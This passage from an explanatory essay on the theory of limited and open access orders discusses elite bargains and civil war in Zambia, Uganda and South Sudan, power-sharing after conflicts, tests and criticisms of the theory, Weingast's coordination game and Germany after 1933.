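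Kelsall, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Political Settlements and Development*, kept the idea of an agreement and tried to measure settlements. They asked specialists to score 42 developing countries over several decades on the breadth of each settlement's "social foundation" and on how far power was concentrated in the leadership. The social foundation is the share of the population in groups that could cause serious disruption if leaders did not win them over. Countries with broader foundations tended to have better social outcomes, such as health, and those with more concentrated power tended to have faster economic growth. These are associations, and growth may itself help leaders to concentrate power.

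### Is holding power circular?

The theory that benefits match holding power can fit any distribution of benefits if the analyst infers the power from the benefits. For example, if the only evidence that a party boss has more holding power than a miller is that the miller paid him, the boss's power cannot explain the payment.

Khan admits that wealth and visible organisation are only a rough guide to a group's power, since determination and strategy are hard to observe. Like Fearon, he thinks many conflicts start because the sides cannot measure each other's power accurately. He therefore starts from the record of past conflicts to judge how groups will respond to a different rule later. This avoids circular reasoning as long as the evidence about power predates the outcome and comes from a separate contest.

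Bangladesh shows that past conflict can be a useful but unreliable test of holding power. The strikes and street battles before the cancelled 2007 election showed that both main parties could do each other serious harm. From this evidence, an analyst in 2011 could have correctly predicted that abolishing the caretaker system would lead to boycotts and violence. The same evidence might have suggested that the BNP could soon force Hasina out, but it failed to do so in 2014. Khan's typology allows excluded groups to be "potentially strong but temporarily repressed", so an analyst could call the BNP weak when it failed in 2014 and strong but repressed after Hasina fell in 2024.

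Kelsall and colleagues' dataset partly solves the problem, because it scores power separately from growth and health. But the specialists who assigned the scores already knew how each country had fared, which may have influenced them. A stricter test would score groups now, by how long they can sustain a strike or how many followers stay when payments stop, and then see which rules they can later block.

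## Elite bargains after civil wars

Civil war tests the holding power of rival groups. When the fighting stops, whoever governs has to decide which former enemies will share offices, army commands and rents. Lindemann (2010), in *Inclusive elite bargains and civil war avoidance*, calls an elite bargain inclusive if the rulers give the country's main ethnic, regional, religious and class groups balanced access to state power, and exclusionary if they favour some groups over others.

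Lindemann measures how inclusive an elite bargain is by comparing each group's share of posts with its share of the population. He counts all ministers and, separately, an "inner core" of the most powerful ones, because a government can look inclusive by handing out minor portfolios. He also counts senior army officers and, as a rough guide to who gets the rents, the directors and managers of state companies.

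### Zambia and Uganda

Uganda became independent from Britain in 1962 and Zambia in 1964. Both had many ethnic groups, none of them dominant. Lindemann counts fifteen civil wars in Uganda by 2008 and none in Zambia. The only attempted insurgency in Zambia killed dozens of people at most.

From 1972 to 1991 Zambia was a one-party state under Kenneth Kaunda, who practised what Zambians called "tribal balancing". Each of the 19 ethnic groups with more than 1 percent of the population held a government post at some point between 1974 and 1990. By informal agreement, the prime minister always came from one of two regions where the opposition had been strong. One prime minister, Nalumino Mundia, had been a political prisoner until 1974. Officers from all five main language groups reached the top of the army, and Kaunda put four trade union leaders on the board of the largest state holding company.

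Lindemann (2010) shows in *Exclusionary elite bargains and civil war onset* that Uganda's rulers relied on much narrower groups. In 1977, under Idi Amin, 19 of the 22 key army officers came from his home region of West Nile or neighbouring Sudan, although only about one in ten Ugandans did. Yoweri Museveni, who won power as a rebel in 1986, promised a broad-based government. Yet in 2007 his own ethnic group, the Banyankole, held about 44 percent of the top army commands while making up 10 percent of the population. His government faced seven insurgencies, more than any other.

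The comparison is suggestive, but Kaunda had an easier task than Uganda's leaders, who inherited an army dominated by northerners and a powerful kingdom, Buganda, that wanted autonomy. Exclusion was also partly a response to danger, since Amin survived about a dozen known coup attempts and killed or removed officers he distrusted. A biased central government can also win support outside the centre. Museveni gave local councils money and jobs, which Lindemann estimates benefited more than 500,000 local elites. LSE's *Increased territorial power sharing* (2011) attributes the declining frequency of Uganda's civil wars to this sharing of power with the districts.

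Zambia's governments used state jobs and assets to keep the peace. By the late 1970s the civil service and state companies employed about 250,000 people, many of them in jobs that served to keep some group content. Lindemann (2011), in *Inclusive Elite Bargains and the Dilemma of Unproductive Peace*, argues that this bloated public sector held back the economy. Later governments used privatisation to pay off potential challengers, and many of the new owners stripped the companies of their assets. He calls the result an unproductive peace, but thinks that a less inclusive bargain would have made war more likely, which would have been worse for the economy too. A collapse in the price of copper, Zambia's main export, in the mid-1970s caused much of the economic damage, so it is hard to tell how much harm the inclusive bargain did.

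### Why rulers exclude dangerous groups

Two countries are too few to judge how much exclusion matters in general. Wimmer, Cederman and Min helped to build a larger dataset, Ethnic Power Relations, which covers 155 countries from 1946 to 2005. Nearly a hundred specialists judged whether each politically relevant ethnic group had a share of central government power in each year. The dataset also includes 146 cases in which an armed organisation began a conflict in a group's name.

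Such a conflict broke out in 0.66 percent of the years in which a group had no share of central power, and in 0.23 percent of the years in which it had one. The second figure includes groups that controlled the government alone and so could not rebel against it. Without them it rises to 0.33 percent, half the rate for excluded groups. After adjustment for income, population, group size and past conflict, excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel as included ones. Groups that had lost power within the previous two years were about five times as likely to, which fits the argument that sudden shifts of power are dangerous. At 0.66 percent a year, only about one excluded group in eight would rebel within twenty years.

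The link between exclusion and civil war is usually explained by resentment, which leaders then mobilise. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) traced events in 15 wars since the Cold War and found that mobilisation around grievances came before the fighting in nine. In the other six, exclusion must have led to war in some other way, if at all.

Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, explains why rulers in sub-Saharan Africa exclude rivals from government despite the risk of civil war. Men who have seized power together usually share control of the army, and none can be sure that the others will not use their soldiers to take everything. Each therefore builds up loyal units, which alarms the rest, and the ruler may purge his partners before they overthrow him. According to a book review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, bringing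 more groups into government lowers the risk of civil war but leaves less for existing members, who then have more reason to attempt a coup.

Suppose a president who keeps a rival general in government has a 10 percent chance each year of losing power to him in a coup. If the president dismisses the general, the chance of a rebellion is 30 percent a year, but rebels from a distant province would capture the capital only one time in five. The president's annual risk of losing power falls to 6 percent, so dismissal is safer for him, although it leaves the country with a high risk of war. If the general's supporters lived close enough to capture the capital half the time, the president's risk would be 15 percent and he would do better to share power.

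Roessler found that rulers were especially likely to exclude the allies who had helped them into office. In the first three years after a purge, these allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had been at the top of government. Some were probably plotting already, so exclusion may account for only part of the increase. In *Trading Coups for Civil War*, Jonathan Powell (2014) likewise found that measures to prevent coups generally raise the risk of civil war.

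Roessler and Ohls argue in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* that power-sharing can last without outside mediators or strong formal institutions only if each side could credibly threaten to retake the state if thrown out. A strong rival makes the ruler accept the risk of a coup, and the ruler's own strength deters the rival from attempting one. As with A and B, neither side can safely disarm. This is a problem for peace agreements that require one side to disarm.

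### Peace agreements and outright victories

Many peace agreements formally guarantee rival groups a share of power. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They found that peace was more likely to last when an agreement shared or divided more kinds of power, whether political, territorial, military or economic. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, examined 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power, and found that fully implementing those terms significantly improved the prospects for peace. But leaders who mean to keep the peace are also more likely to merge their armies, so implementation may partly reflect good intentions that would have kept the peace anyway.

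*The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"* (Pospieszna and Schneider, 2013) concludes that power-sharing rules do not prevent wars from recurring, and that the outcome of the war does more to determine whether a country adopts them. Scholars disagree partly because they define power-sharing differently. James Fearon and David Laitin counted only nine cases after civil wars since 1945, while Hartzell and Hoddie's broader definition yields far more. *Power Sharing* (Bormann et al., 2019) compared constitutional rules with the actual distribution of offices and found that the rules reduced ethnic conflict mostly by leading governments to include more groups in practice.

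In *Ending Civil Wars* (2010), the political scientist Monica Duffy Toft argued for letting one side win. In her data on civil wars from 1940 to 2002, those that ended in negotiated settlements were roughly twice as likely to start again as those that ended in victory, and rebel victories were the most stable. Her main example of a successful rebel victory is Museveni's in Uganda, the same government that faced seven insurgencies in Lindemann's count. The two findings are compatible, because a victor can destroy one enemy and then make new ones by excluding other groups. Her comparison is also a weak guide for mediators, since wars tend to end in negotiation where neither side can win.

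In 2018 the UK government's Stabilisation Unit, which advised on conflicts abroad, published a synthesis of 21 case studies by Christine Cheng, Jonathan Goodhand and Patrick Meehan. They concluded that agreements are more likely to reduce violence if the benefits they hand out match the real distribution of power, much as Khan would expect. Foreign mediators often failed to see this distribution or pushed for terms that ignored it. Some bargains collapsed, others held but let a small elite capture the state, and only some led to broader development. The case studies cannot establish how often a mismatch between benefits and power leads to war.

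### South Sudan

South Sudan's leaders paid for a very inclusive military coalition until they could no longer afford it. The 2005 peace agreement ended more than twenty years of war between Sudan's government and southern rebels, and gave the south its own government and half the net revenue from its oil. Several southern militias had fought for Sudan's government. In 2006 Salva Kiir, the south's new leader, brought the largest group of them into his army and kept their commanders loyal with ranks and salaries.

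In *When Kleptocracy Becomes Insolvent*, Alex de Waal (2014) describes how South Sudan's payments to commanders rewarded rebellion, as similar payments may have done in eastern Congo. A commander could rebel, negotiate and return with a higher rank. By independence in 2011, the army had more than 200,000 people on its payroll and several hundred generals. Oil supplied about 98 percent of the government's revenue.

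In January 2012 the government stopped oil production in a dispute with Sudan over the fees for using its pipeline. Production did not resume until the spring of 2013. That July, Kiir dismissed his vice president and rival, Riek Machar, along with the entire cabinet. In December, fighting broke out within the presidential guard in the capital, Juba. Soldiers loyal to Kiir killed Nuer civilians, members of Machar's ethnic group, and much of the army split along ethnic lines. A later study estimated that the war led to almost 400,000 deaths.

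De Waal blames the coalition's collapse on the loss of money. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because the coalition survived more than a year without oil income and broke apart after the oil had started to flow again, though the government was by then in debt. Roessler's explanation fits the final months better, since the war began five months after Kiir purged a former ally who had his own soldiers. The two accounts are compatible, because having less money to hand out gave Kiir more reason to fear his partners and less to offer them for staying.

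A first agreement in 2015 collapsed within a year. The second, in September 2018, made Machar first vice president, with four other vice presidents, and provided for 35 ministers and a parliament of 550 members. The two sides were supposed to merge their forces, but they trained only some of the soldiers and often left them unpaid. In February 2024 the pipeline that carried most of South Sudan's oil broke in Sudan, which was then at war, and exports through it stopped for about a year.

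In March 2025 a Nuer militia overran an army base at Nasir, in north-eastern South Sudan. The government accused Machar's party of involvement, which it denied, and put him under house arrest. Uganda sent troops to support President Kiir. In September prosecutors charged Machar with murder, treason and crimes against humanity, and Kiir suspended him as first vice-president. By early 2026 government and opposition forces were fighting in Jonglei state. Elections, which the parties had postponed several times, were due that December. By Roessler and Ohls's reasoning, Ugandan help may have weakened the agreement even as it protected the government, because a president with foreign troops in his capital has less to fear from a partner he throws out.

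### What happened to property

In Uganda, control of valuable property depended on control of the army. In 1972 Amin expelled about 50,000 Asians, whose community owned perhaps half of the country's wealth. The state took over the largest companies and distributed thousands of smaller businesses, mostly to soldiers, Nubians and Muslims from Buganda. When Amin fell in 1979, his supporters fled, and close associates of the new president, Yusuf Lule, took a large share of the businesses they left behind. Museveni later returned many properties to Asian owners. But when his government privatised state companies, his brother and a relative by marriage were deeply involved in the resulting scandals and never faced criminal charges.

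Angola's government won the civil war outright. Its troops killed the UNITA rebel leader, Jonas Savimbi, in February 2002, and UNITA's generals signed a ceasefire in April. The government took several thousand rebels into the army and let UNITA sit in parliament, but kept control of the oil money. The two sides have not gone back to war. But peace did not make poor people's homes secure. *They Pushed Down the Houses* (Human Rights Watch 2007) documents 18 mass evictions in the capital, Luanda, between 2002 and 2006, in which officials and police destroyed more than 3,000 houses. Few of the residents had formal title.

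Even the winners' fortunes depended on who was in office. Isabel dos Santos, the daughter of President José Eduardo dos Santos, held large stakes in banking and telecommunications. João Lourenço succeeded her father in 2017 and soon dismissed her as head of the state oil company, and a court froze her Angolan assets in 2019. Prosecutors accused her of costing the state more than a billion dollars, which she denies. The case may be sound, but prosecutors did not bring it while her father was president.

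Bosnia's settlement divided power far more evenly. The 1995 Dayton agreement created a presidency with one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member, and promised that people who had fled would get their homes back. About half the population had left home during the war, and local authorities had given many of the empty houses and flats to members of their own ethnic group. These authorities had little reason to evict their supporters, so at first few owners recovered their homes. Sharing power among the leaders of the three groups did not by itself protect people who owned property where another group was in control.

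That changed when the High Representative, the foreign official who oversaw the civilian side of the peace, gained the power to impose laws and dismiss officials. In 1999 he imposed matching property laws throughout the country and removed 22 officials, some of them for blocking returns. By the end of 2004 local authorities had settled more than 90 percent of about 200,000 claims. The rule was impersonal, since anyone who could prove a pre-war right to a home could reclaim it, whatever their ethnicity. Many claimants then sold or exchanged their homes and stayed in areas where their own group was the majority.

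Owners in Bosnia recovered their property under a general rule because someone outside the bargain could enforce it. NATO initially sent about 60,000 troops to a country of fewer than four million people, and few other countries can expect a force of that size. Some evidence suggests that a bargain among former enemies can also strengthen the courts from within. Hartzell and Hoddie (2019), in *Power Sharing and the Rule of Law*, found a positive relationship between power-sharing and the rule of law in countries that had civil wars between 1948 and 2006. They argue that power-sharing constrains governments and makes judges feel safer, but former enemies who trust each other enough to share power may also find it easier to build independent courts.

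## Tests and criticisms of the theory

Much of the evidence so far comes from individual countries or from research on related questions, such as why civil wars start. North and colleagues also make worldwide claims. They argue that rich countries are rich mainly because their economies shrink less, that the doorstep conditions prepare a country for open access, and that there are two basic types of modern society. Any of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

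### Do rich countries shrink less?

A country's average growth depends on how fast it grows in good years, how fast it shrinks in bad ones, and how often each occurs. In the book's figures for 1950 to 2004, poorer countries grew faster than rich ones in good years, but they had more bad years and shrank faster in them. Countries with incomes below $20,000 a head grew in 66% of years, by 5.35% on average, and shrank in the other 34%, by 4.88% on average. Good years therefore added 3.53 points a year to their average growth, and bad years took away 1.66. In rich countries without oil, good years added 3.26 points and bad years took away only 0.37, so these countries grew about one point a year faster overall.

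Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, made the same calculation for longer periods. Wallis is one of the three people who developed the theory, but the data are public. The figures are in percentage points a year, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Countries and period | Added by good years | Lost in bad years | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
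| Below $2,000 a head, 1950–2011 | 2.48 | 1.63 | 0.85 |
| Above $20,000 a head, without major oil producers, 1950–2011 | 3.19 | 0.37 | 2.83 |
| 18 European and New World countries, 1820–1870 | 2.47 | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| The same 18 countries, 1950–2008 | 2.72 | 0.16 | 2.55 |

Bad years account for 64 percent of the gap in growth between the poorest and richest countries. If the poorest had kept their own good years but had the rich countries' bad ones, they would have grown by about 2.1 percent a year instead of 0.85. Over sixty years, their income would have risen to 3.5 times its starting level instead of about 1.7 times.

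The same data support the theory less well for middle-income countries. Countries with incomes between $5,000 and $20,000 shrank faster and more often than the rich ones, but they grew much faster in good years, and average growth in both groups was between 2.8 and 3.0 percent. An unsteady country can therefore match the average growth rate of a steady one, although it will not catch up. Both studies also sort countries by their income in 2000, near the end of the period, so a country that had many slumps before then is more likely to be in a poor group. Sorting by income at the start would show whether countries that were already rich went on to have fewer slumps.

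The historical record supports the claim that economic shrinking matters for long-run growth. In the four European countries whose records go back to the thirteenth or fourteenth century, years of expansion and years of contraction were about equally common before the nineteenth century. Britain's average growth rose from 0.15 percent a year in the first half of the eighteenth century to 0.43 percent in the second, when the Industrial Revolution began. Average growth in years of expansion slowed from 2.85 to 2.47 percent, but the average fall in years of contraction dropped from 2.78 to 1.98 percent.

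Open access is harder to credit for the improvement, because the dates do not match well. Britain became steadier in the eighteenth century, decades before the Reform Act of 1832 and the company law of 1844. In the group of 18 countries, about one year in three was bad before 1950 and about one in eight afterwards. By 1950 Britain, France and the United States had been open access orders for generations. Some of the 18, such as Spain and Portugal, opened much later, which may explain part of the delay. A better test would compare when each country opened with when its slumps became rarer.

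Broadberry and Wallis attribute the improvement to institutions, largely by ruling out other causes. The shift from farming, which is volatile, to industry seems to explain little of it. Agriculture's share of British output halved between 1381 and 1841, but when they recalculated growth for 1800–1870 with the medieval shares, it fell only from 2.07 to 1.74 percent a year. Technical progress that improved every year should have made good years better too, and it did not. Population growth doesn't explain the change either, because England's population boomed after 1750, when a theory of scarce land would predict falling incomes. Studies of British budgets after 1945 found that government attempts to steady the economy probably made it less stable.

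In a 2017 working paper, Broadberry and Wallis also considered the changing incidence of war. In the 2025 article, they replace it with stabilisation policy in their list of main factors and relate slumps to political instability, including coups, civil wars and new constitutions. Their reasoning is plausible, but several small causes could together have a large effect, and a slump can also cause a coup.

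### Testing the doorstep conditions

Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn tested the doorstep conditions in 2012 with data on 108 countries. The International Monetary Fund published their work as a working paper that does not represent its own views. They scored each country on 31 criteria, grouped as follows:

- **Rule of law for elites:** whether rules for elites exist, whether the courts are independent and impartial, and whether elites obey their decisions.
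- **Lasting organisations:** how stable and permanent the political system is, and how easily people can create independent organisations.
- **Control of the military:** whether politicians control the armed forces, whether the military interferes in politics, and how much armed violence there is.

A country's score for each condition is the average of its criteria divided by the average for all countries, so a score of 1 is typical. High-income countries scored 1.27 overall, middle-income countries 0.91 and low-income countries 0.80. The scores also rose with democracy, spending on education and bank lending to private firms, and fell with corruption. All the full democracies on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index were more than three quarters of the way up the scale for rule of law among elites.

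These results fit the theory, but some of the rankings are strange. The index places Bahrain and Kazakhstan above the United States for control of the military, although members of Bahrain's royal family command its armed forces. The measure of armed violence in society may lower the American score. Sri Lanka, whose long civil war ended only in 2009, ranks above France for lasting organisations. These rankings support North and colleagues' earlier warning that "no straightforward measures of our concepts exist".

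The three scores are also closely related, which could mean that the conditions support one another, as the theory claims. But Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn point out that this relationship may partly reflect a "consistency bias". The criteria come from the same few databases, whose compilers check each country's scores against one another. The compilers of the database that supplied 17 of the 31 criteria also chose their indicators with this theory in mind.

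A rich country can afford better courts, so a correlation between courts and income does not show which causes which. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn tried to separate the two effects statistically. Suppose income depends on the doorstep score with strength α, the score depends on income with strength β, and unrelated disturbances affect both. A researcher can measure three numbers in one group of countries: the variation in income, the variation in the score, and how closely the two move together. These are too few to find the four unknowns, which are α, β and the sizes of the two disturbances. A second group adds three numbers and only two unknowns, the sizes of its own disturbances, as long as α and β are the same in both groups. The researcher can then solve for all six unknowns if the relative size of the disturbances differs between the groups.

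One study divided countries by colonial history and found that the doorstep conditions influenced economic and political outcomes, and each other, to varying degrees. It concluded that the results broadly confirm the theory. However, its method assumes that better courts have the same effect in former colonies as elsewhere. North and colleagues argue that the same institution works differently in limited and open access orders, and most former colonies are limited access orders. If they are right, the study's assumption is probably false.

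The study also covers countries at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the doorstep conditions come before open access. Nicolas Meisel and Jacques Ould Aoudia, who worked on the main database, found two routes from low to high growth. One resembles the doorstep conditions. Several Asian countries took the other, in which a strong government reduces uncertainty by coordinating the economy, while many dealings remain informal. This is evidence against the claim that the conditions are necessary for rapid growth, though a country can grow fast for decades without reaching open access.

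Yearly scores for each country would allow a much better test. The Varieties of Democracy project, which collects experts' judgements about political institutions, has scores for judicial independence and other matters that go back more than a century. Researchers could use them to see whether the conditions usually improved before countries opened access, and how often countries met the conditions but went no further.

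### Two types or several?

If there are really two types of society, countries should cluster at two levels with few in between. The book's figures show some sign of a jump. Countries with incomes between $10,000 and $15,000 had 21 trade and business associations per million people, those between $15,000 and $20,000 had 27, and those above $20,000 had 64. Regional and local governments accounted for 30 percent of public spending in the richest group and at most 16 percent in any poorer group. But the richest group covers a wide range of incomes, so its averages could be much higher even if both measures rose gradually with income.

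Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn combined countries' doorstep scores with other measures and plotted how the countries clustered. With corruption or income inequality, they found two clusters, as the theory suggests. With democracy, they found three, including a middle group of countries with flawed or partial democracy and average or below-average doorstep scores.

Former Soviet bloc countries have drawn particular attention because many combine open and closed institutions. Robinson, in *‘Natural’ States and the Development of Democracy*, considers how they might fit into the theory. Ademmer, Langbein and Börzel, in *Varieties of Limited Access Orders*, scored seven post-Soviet states separately for political and economic access and identified four types of limited access order. They found that a regime can remain stable with different degrees of openness in politics and the economy, which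 challenges North and colleagues' claim that the two have to match.

A ruler might let people start businesses fairly freely while keeping tight control of elections. Singapore, which is rich but scores low on democracy in the book's own table, looks somewhat like this. Elections may instead be competitive while a few tycoons control the main industries, as in Ukraine for much of the period after independence. The second combination is probably less stable, because an election can bring in a government that wants to redistribute the tycoons' rents, and the tycoons have the money to fight back.

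Thailand is another difficult case because its economy is much more open than its politics. Promsopha and Vion (2017), who applied the theory critically to the country, describe it as being in a "limited order trap". Thais can register companies and trade widely, and the country has many large and long-lived firms. But the army overthrew elected governments in 2006 and 2014. The Move Forward party won the most seats in the 2023 election, yet senators appointed under the former military government kept its leader out of office, and the Constitutional Court dissolved the party in 2024. Thailand is clearly not an open access order, but calling it a limited access order gives little idea of this difference between its economy and its politics.

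North and colleagues could reply that such mixtures are temporary, since they expect economic and political access to move together in the long run, but this is hard to test unless they say how long a mixture can last. Mixed political systems do seem to lower incomes. *The Political U* covers about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024 and estimates that income per head is about 20 percent lower in hybrid regimes than in either democracies or autocracies. It does not attribute this effect to the disruption of changing regimes. The finding supports the idea that half-open politics brings its own problems, but it is less favourable to the idea that democracies have a large advantage over every kind of closed regime. However, the study classifies political systems, and a country it counts as a democracy may not be open to new firms.

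On this evidence, the contrast between Denmark and Chad is real, but two categories, limited access and open access, are too few to describe the countries in between. Separate scores for economic and political access would be more useful, especially for advising a government on which to open first.

### Whose incentives?

In a 2010 review, according to Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn, the political scientist Robert Bates objected that the book devotes much of its effort to describing and classifying societies and too little to the forces that produce them. Van Bavel and colleagues agree that without clear incentives it is hard to tell what problems people in the theory face or which strategies are open to them. In the numerical example, A's decision to fight depends on his share of income, his chance of winning and the damage from war, but the book seldom estimates these for a real duke or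 general.

The objection applies more to the general theory than to the historical cases. In the chapter on English land law, judges wanted more business and landowners wanted to avoid dues, and these motives explain much of what happened. Van Besouw and colleagues' formal model also supplies some of the missing incentives.

Both the book and the model mostly treat a society as if it had no neighbours. Van Bavel and colleagues defend this as a simplification, but note that others have criticised it. The omission seems serious in several cases. Foreign armies helped bring down Mobutu in Congo, William III brought an army to England in 1688, and Ugandan troops protect South Sudan's president. Foreign soldiers can keep a coalition in power despite a poor balance of rents and power, or defeat a well-balanced one.

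Van Bavel and colleagues also think that the book dates the rise of independent organisations too late. If the medieval guilds and towns they describe were already independent of the state, historians should look for the origins of open access centuries before the doorstep conditions appeared in England.

Long-run growth figures partly support this argument. In the Netherlands, income per head was trending upward long before 1800, and the country had fewer long slumps between 1348 and 1870 than Italy or Spain. Yet Italy, where medieval towns and guilds were at least as independent as in the Low Countries, had no lasting rise in income before the nineteenth century. Independent local organisations may have helped, but they were clearly not enough. North and colleagues could reasonably reply that Italy lacked a state that could control its armed forces, but they would need evidence for this,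 as for any other explanation.

### Is open access an idealised market?

Gray argues that North kept more of his earlier economics than he admitted. In her view, the theory still assumes that people calculate what is best for themselves, and it still uses a competitive market without rents as the standard for open access orders. If she is right, the label "limited access" may mean only that a country differs from an ideal that no rich country meets either.

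North and colleagues have a good answer to part of this criticism. They say that people in open access orders also seek rents, but argue that competition erodes those rents. They also don't describe open access governments as small or as leaving markets alone. In their figures, governments at all levels spent 53 percent of national income in countries with incomes above $20,000 a head, compared with 27 to 40 percent in the poorer groups, and they treat schools, roads and social insurance as normal parts of open access.

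The claim that open access quickly erodes high profits is open to question. American railroads kept their market power for decades after general incorporation laws, and a modern firm with patents or a very large network of customers may stay highly profitable for a long time. Researchers could test the claim by comparing how long firms stay unusually profitable in countries with more and less open access. If profits last equally long in both, Gray would be right that the theory exaggerates the difference.

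Gray also thinks that the theory neglects capabilities, rights and freedom. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn's findings partly answer this criticism, since countries with higher doorstep scores gave their people more equal access to schools, health care and public jobs. But income inequality seemed to fall only among countries already close to open access. If poor countries follow the same path, a government that concentrates on keeping elites content could leave ordinary people waiting generations for inequality to fall, which is much of what worries Gray. A comparison of countries at one time cannot show whether poor countries will follow that path.

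### Could evidence refute the theory?

Van Bavel and colleagues think the theory's abstractness is one reason the book has had limited influence on research, although scholars widely regard the book as important.

The theory treats the doorstep conditions as matters of degree, does not claim that meeting them always leads to open access, and allows countries to move backwards. Each allowance is reasonable on its own, but together they make it difficult to say what historical evidence would count against the theory.

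Broad frameworks are often hard to refute with a single case, but that does not make them worthless. No single case could refute the general idea that people respond to incentives, yet economists can test particular predictions that follow from it. North and colleagues invited others to turn their concepts into measures, and some of their claims have proved testable. In 2009 they called their view that modern growth came from eliminating bad years "merely an assertion", because nobody had annual income figures for earlier centuries. Historians have since produced such figures for several European countries, and the assertion has held up fairly well.

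Researchers could make other parts of the theory testable by defining its terms before looking at outcomes. They would need to specify how many people must be able to form organisations before access counts as open, how long a mixture of open and closed institutions may last, and how many armed groups outside the government's control are too many. A country that kept its economy and politics closed for two generations and still had as few bad years as the rich democracies would then be strong evidence against the theory. So would a country that achieved lasting open access while rival elites had their own armies.

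## How open access orders last and how they fail

The oldest open access orders have lasted only about two centuries, but North and colleagues expect open access to be hard to reverse. Politicians there, as elsewhere, would like to reward friends and shut out rivals, but in their theory anyone who does so on a large scale will probably lose office.

If a governing party lets only its supporters run lorries, the hauliers it shuts out can form an association or give money to the opposition. Freight becomes more expensive, so bakers and builders who never cared about lorry licences start to complain. Trade slows, and because the government relies on broad taxes on income and sales, it has less to spend on its own voters. Firms that can move abroad may leave. The opposition can then win votes by promising to open the trade again. North and colleagues think that most interest groups foresee such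 reactions and ask for less than they would like. Even garden clubs and football leagues help keep access open, because their members already know each other and can organise quickly against a dangerous government.

The economist Mancur Olson was more pessimistic about interest groups because a few producers organise more easily than many consumers. If a tariff gives ten firms 1 million each and costs 20 million shoppers 1 each, the firms will lobby for it and the shoppers will not organise against it. North and colleagues accept that farmers and mid-century American airlines won protection in this way, but reply that cartels have not taken over the whole economy of any open access order. Their argument applies better to a government that tries to close much of the economy at once than to one that hands out favours firm by firm.

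A party also leaves office more readily if it loses little by doing so. Constitutions help by putting some matters, such as the defeated side's property and its right to run again, beyond the winner's reach. General rules for public services help too. If everyone who loses a job can claim unemployment benefit, officials cannot withhold it from opposition voters the way Mexico's ruling party withheld water and electricity.

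### Weingast's coordination game

Open access orders depend on people reacting when a government breaks the rules, including people it has not harmed. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler can rob one group as long as another stays passive, but loses power if the two resist together.

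These numbers are illustrative and are not Weingast's. Farmers and merchants each earn 10 a year, and the ruler tries to take 4 from the merchants. Resisting costs a group 1 and works only if both groups resist.

| | Merchants submit | Merchants resist |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmers stay passive** | Farmers 10, merchants 6 | Farmers 10, merchants 5 |
| **Farmers resist** | Farmers 9, merchants 6 | Farmers 9, merchants 9 |

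If only this year counts, the farmers always do better by staying passive. The merchants expect to gain from resisting only if they think there is more than a one in four chance that the farmers will join them. A ruler who knows this can take the money safely.

The farmers may choose differently if they expect the ruler to rob them later. Suppose that if they stay passive, the two groups never help each other again and the ruler robs the farmers in a fraction q of later years. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the farmers save 1 now by staying passive and lose 36q in later years. If they expect the merchants to resist too, they should therefore help them whenever q is above about 3 percent.

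A clever ruler would share the loot. If he gives the farmers half of what he takes from the merchants, staying passive leaves them 3 better off this year than resisting would, and earns them an average of 2 − 6q in each later year. They should then resist only if q is above about 39 percent. A king who divides a seized estate among the other lords uses the same method.

Groups that are willing to help each other must still agree on what counts as a violation. Merchants may call a new levy robbery while farmers think it is an ordinary tax. Weingast argues that groups in different positions are unlikely to settle such disagreements on their own, and a constitution or a pact between elites can help by publicly defining the limits on officials. These limits last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) extend the point to law in general in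 *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, arguing that ordinary people can enforce rules together only if they share a view of which acts deserve punishment.

The ruler also needs officials to carry out his orders. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018) argue in *Consolidated democracy, constitutional stability, and the rule of law* that officials have less reason to obey an unlawful order if they expect the next government to refuse to enforce it. A tax inspector who seizes a shop for the president's cousin gains little if a later court will hand it back. This protection is weakest when officials believe the government will never lose power.

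### Germany after 1933

North and colleagues contrast Argentina and Brazil, where armies took power during the Great Depression, with Britain, France and the United States, which changed their policies but kept their political systems. They classify Germany as a mature limited access order that slid back, so they would not count its collapse as a failure of open access.

That classification is defensible but convenient. Germans had been able to form companies by registration since 1870, and all adults had been able to vote since 1919. But political parties had private armies, and by 1932 the Nazi stormtroopers outnumbered the regular army about four to one. Germany also had many clubs and associations, but these can help people organise for any purpose, and they did not protect the country. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that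 the Nazi Party recruited members faster in towns with more clubs and associations. The link was weaker in Prussia, which had a stable government for most of the period.

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Four weeks later, after a fire at the parliament building, an emergency decree suspended the constitution's guarantees of free speech, assembly and property. On 23 March parliament let the cabinet make laws without it. Only the Social Democrats voted against this, since the police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. On 2 May stormtroopers occupied the trade unions' offices, and the regime took the unions' funds. By mid-July new laws let the state confiscate the property of Communists, and then of anyone it called an enemy of the people and the state.

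Many people who might have objected expected to gain. On 20 February 1933 about two dozen leading businessmen met Hitler and pledged some 3 million marks to his election campaign, after Hermann Göring told them it would be the last election for at least ten years. They disliked the unions and welcomed their abolition.

In Nazi Germany, most owners who were neither Jewish nor political opponents kept their homes, shops and factories, and many grew richer. The state sold back its shares in large banks that it had rescued in 1931. Ernst Fraenkel, a lawyer who practised in Berlin until he fled in 1938, described the arrangement in *The Dual State* (1941). Ordinary courts went on enforcing contracts and deeds, but the political authorities could remove any case from the courts by declaring it political.

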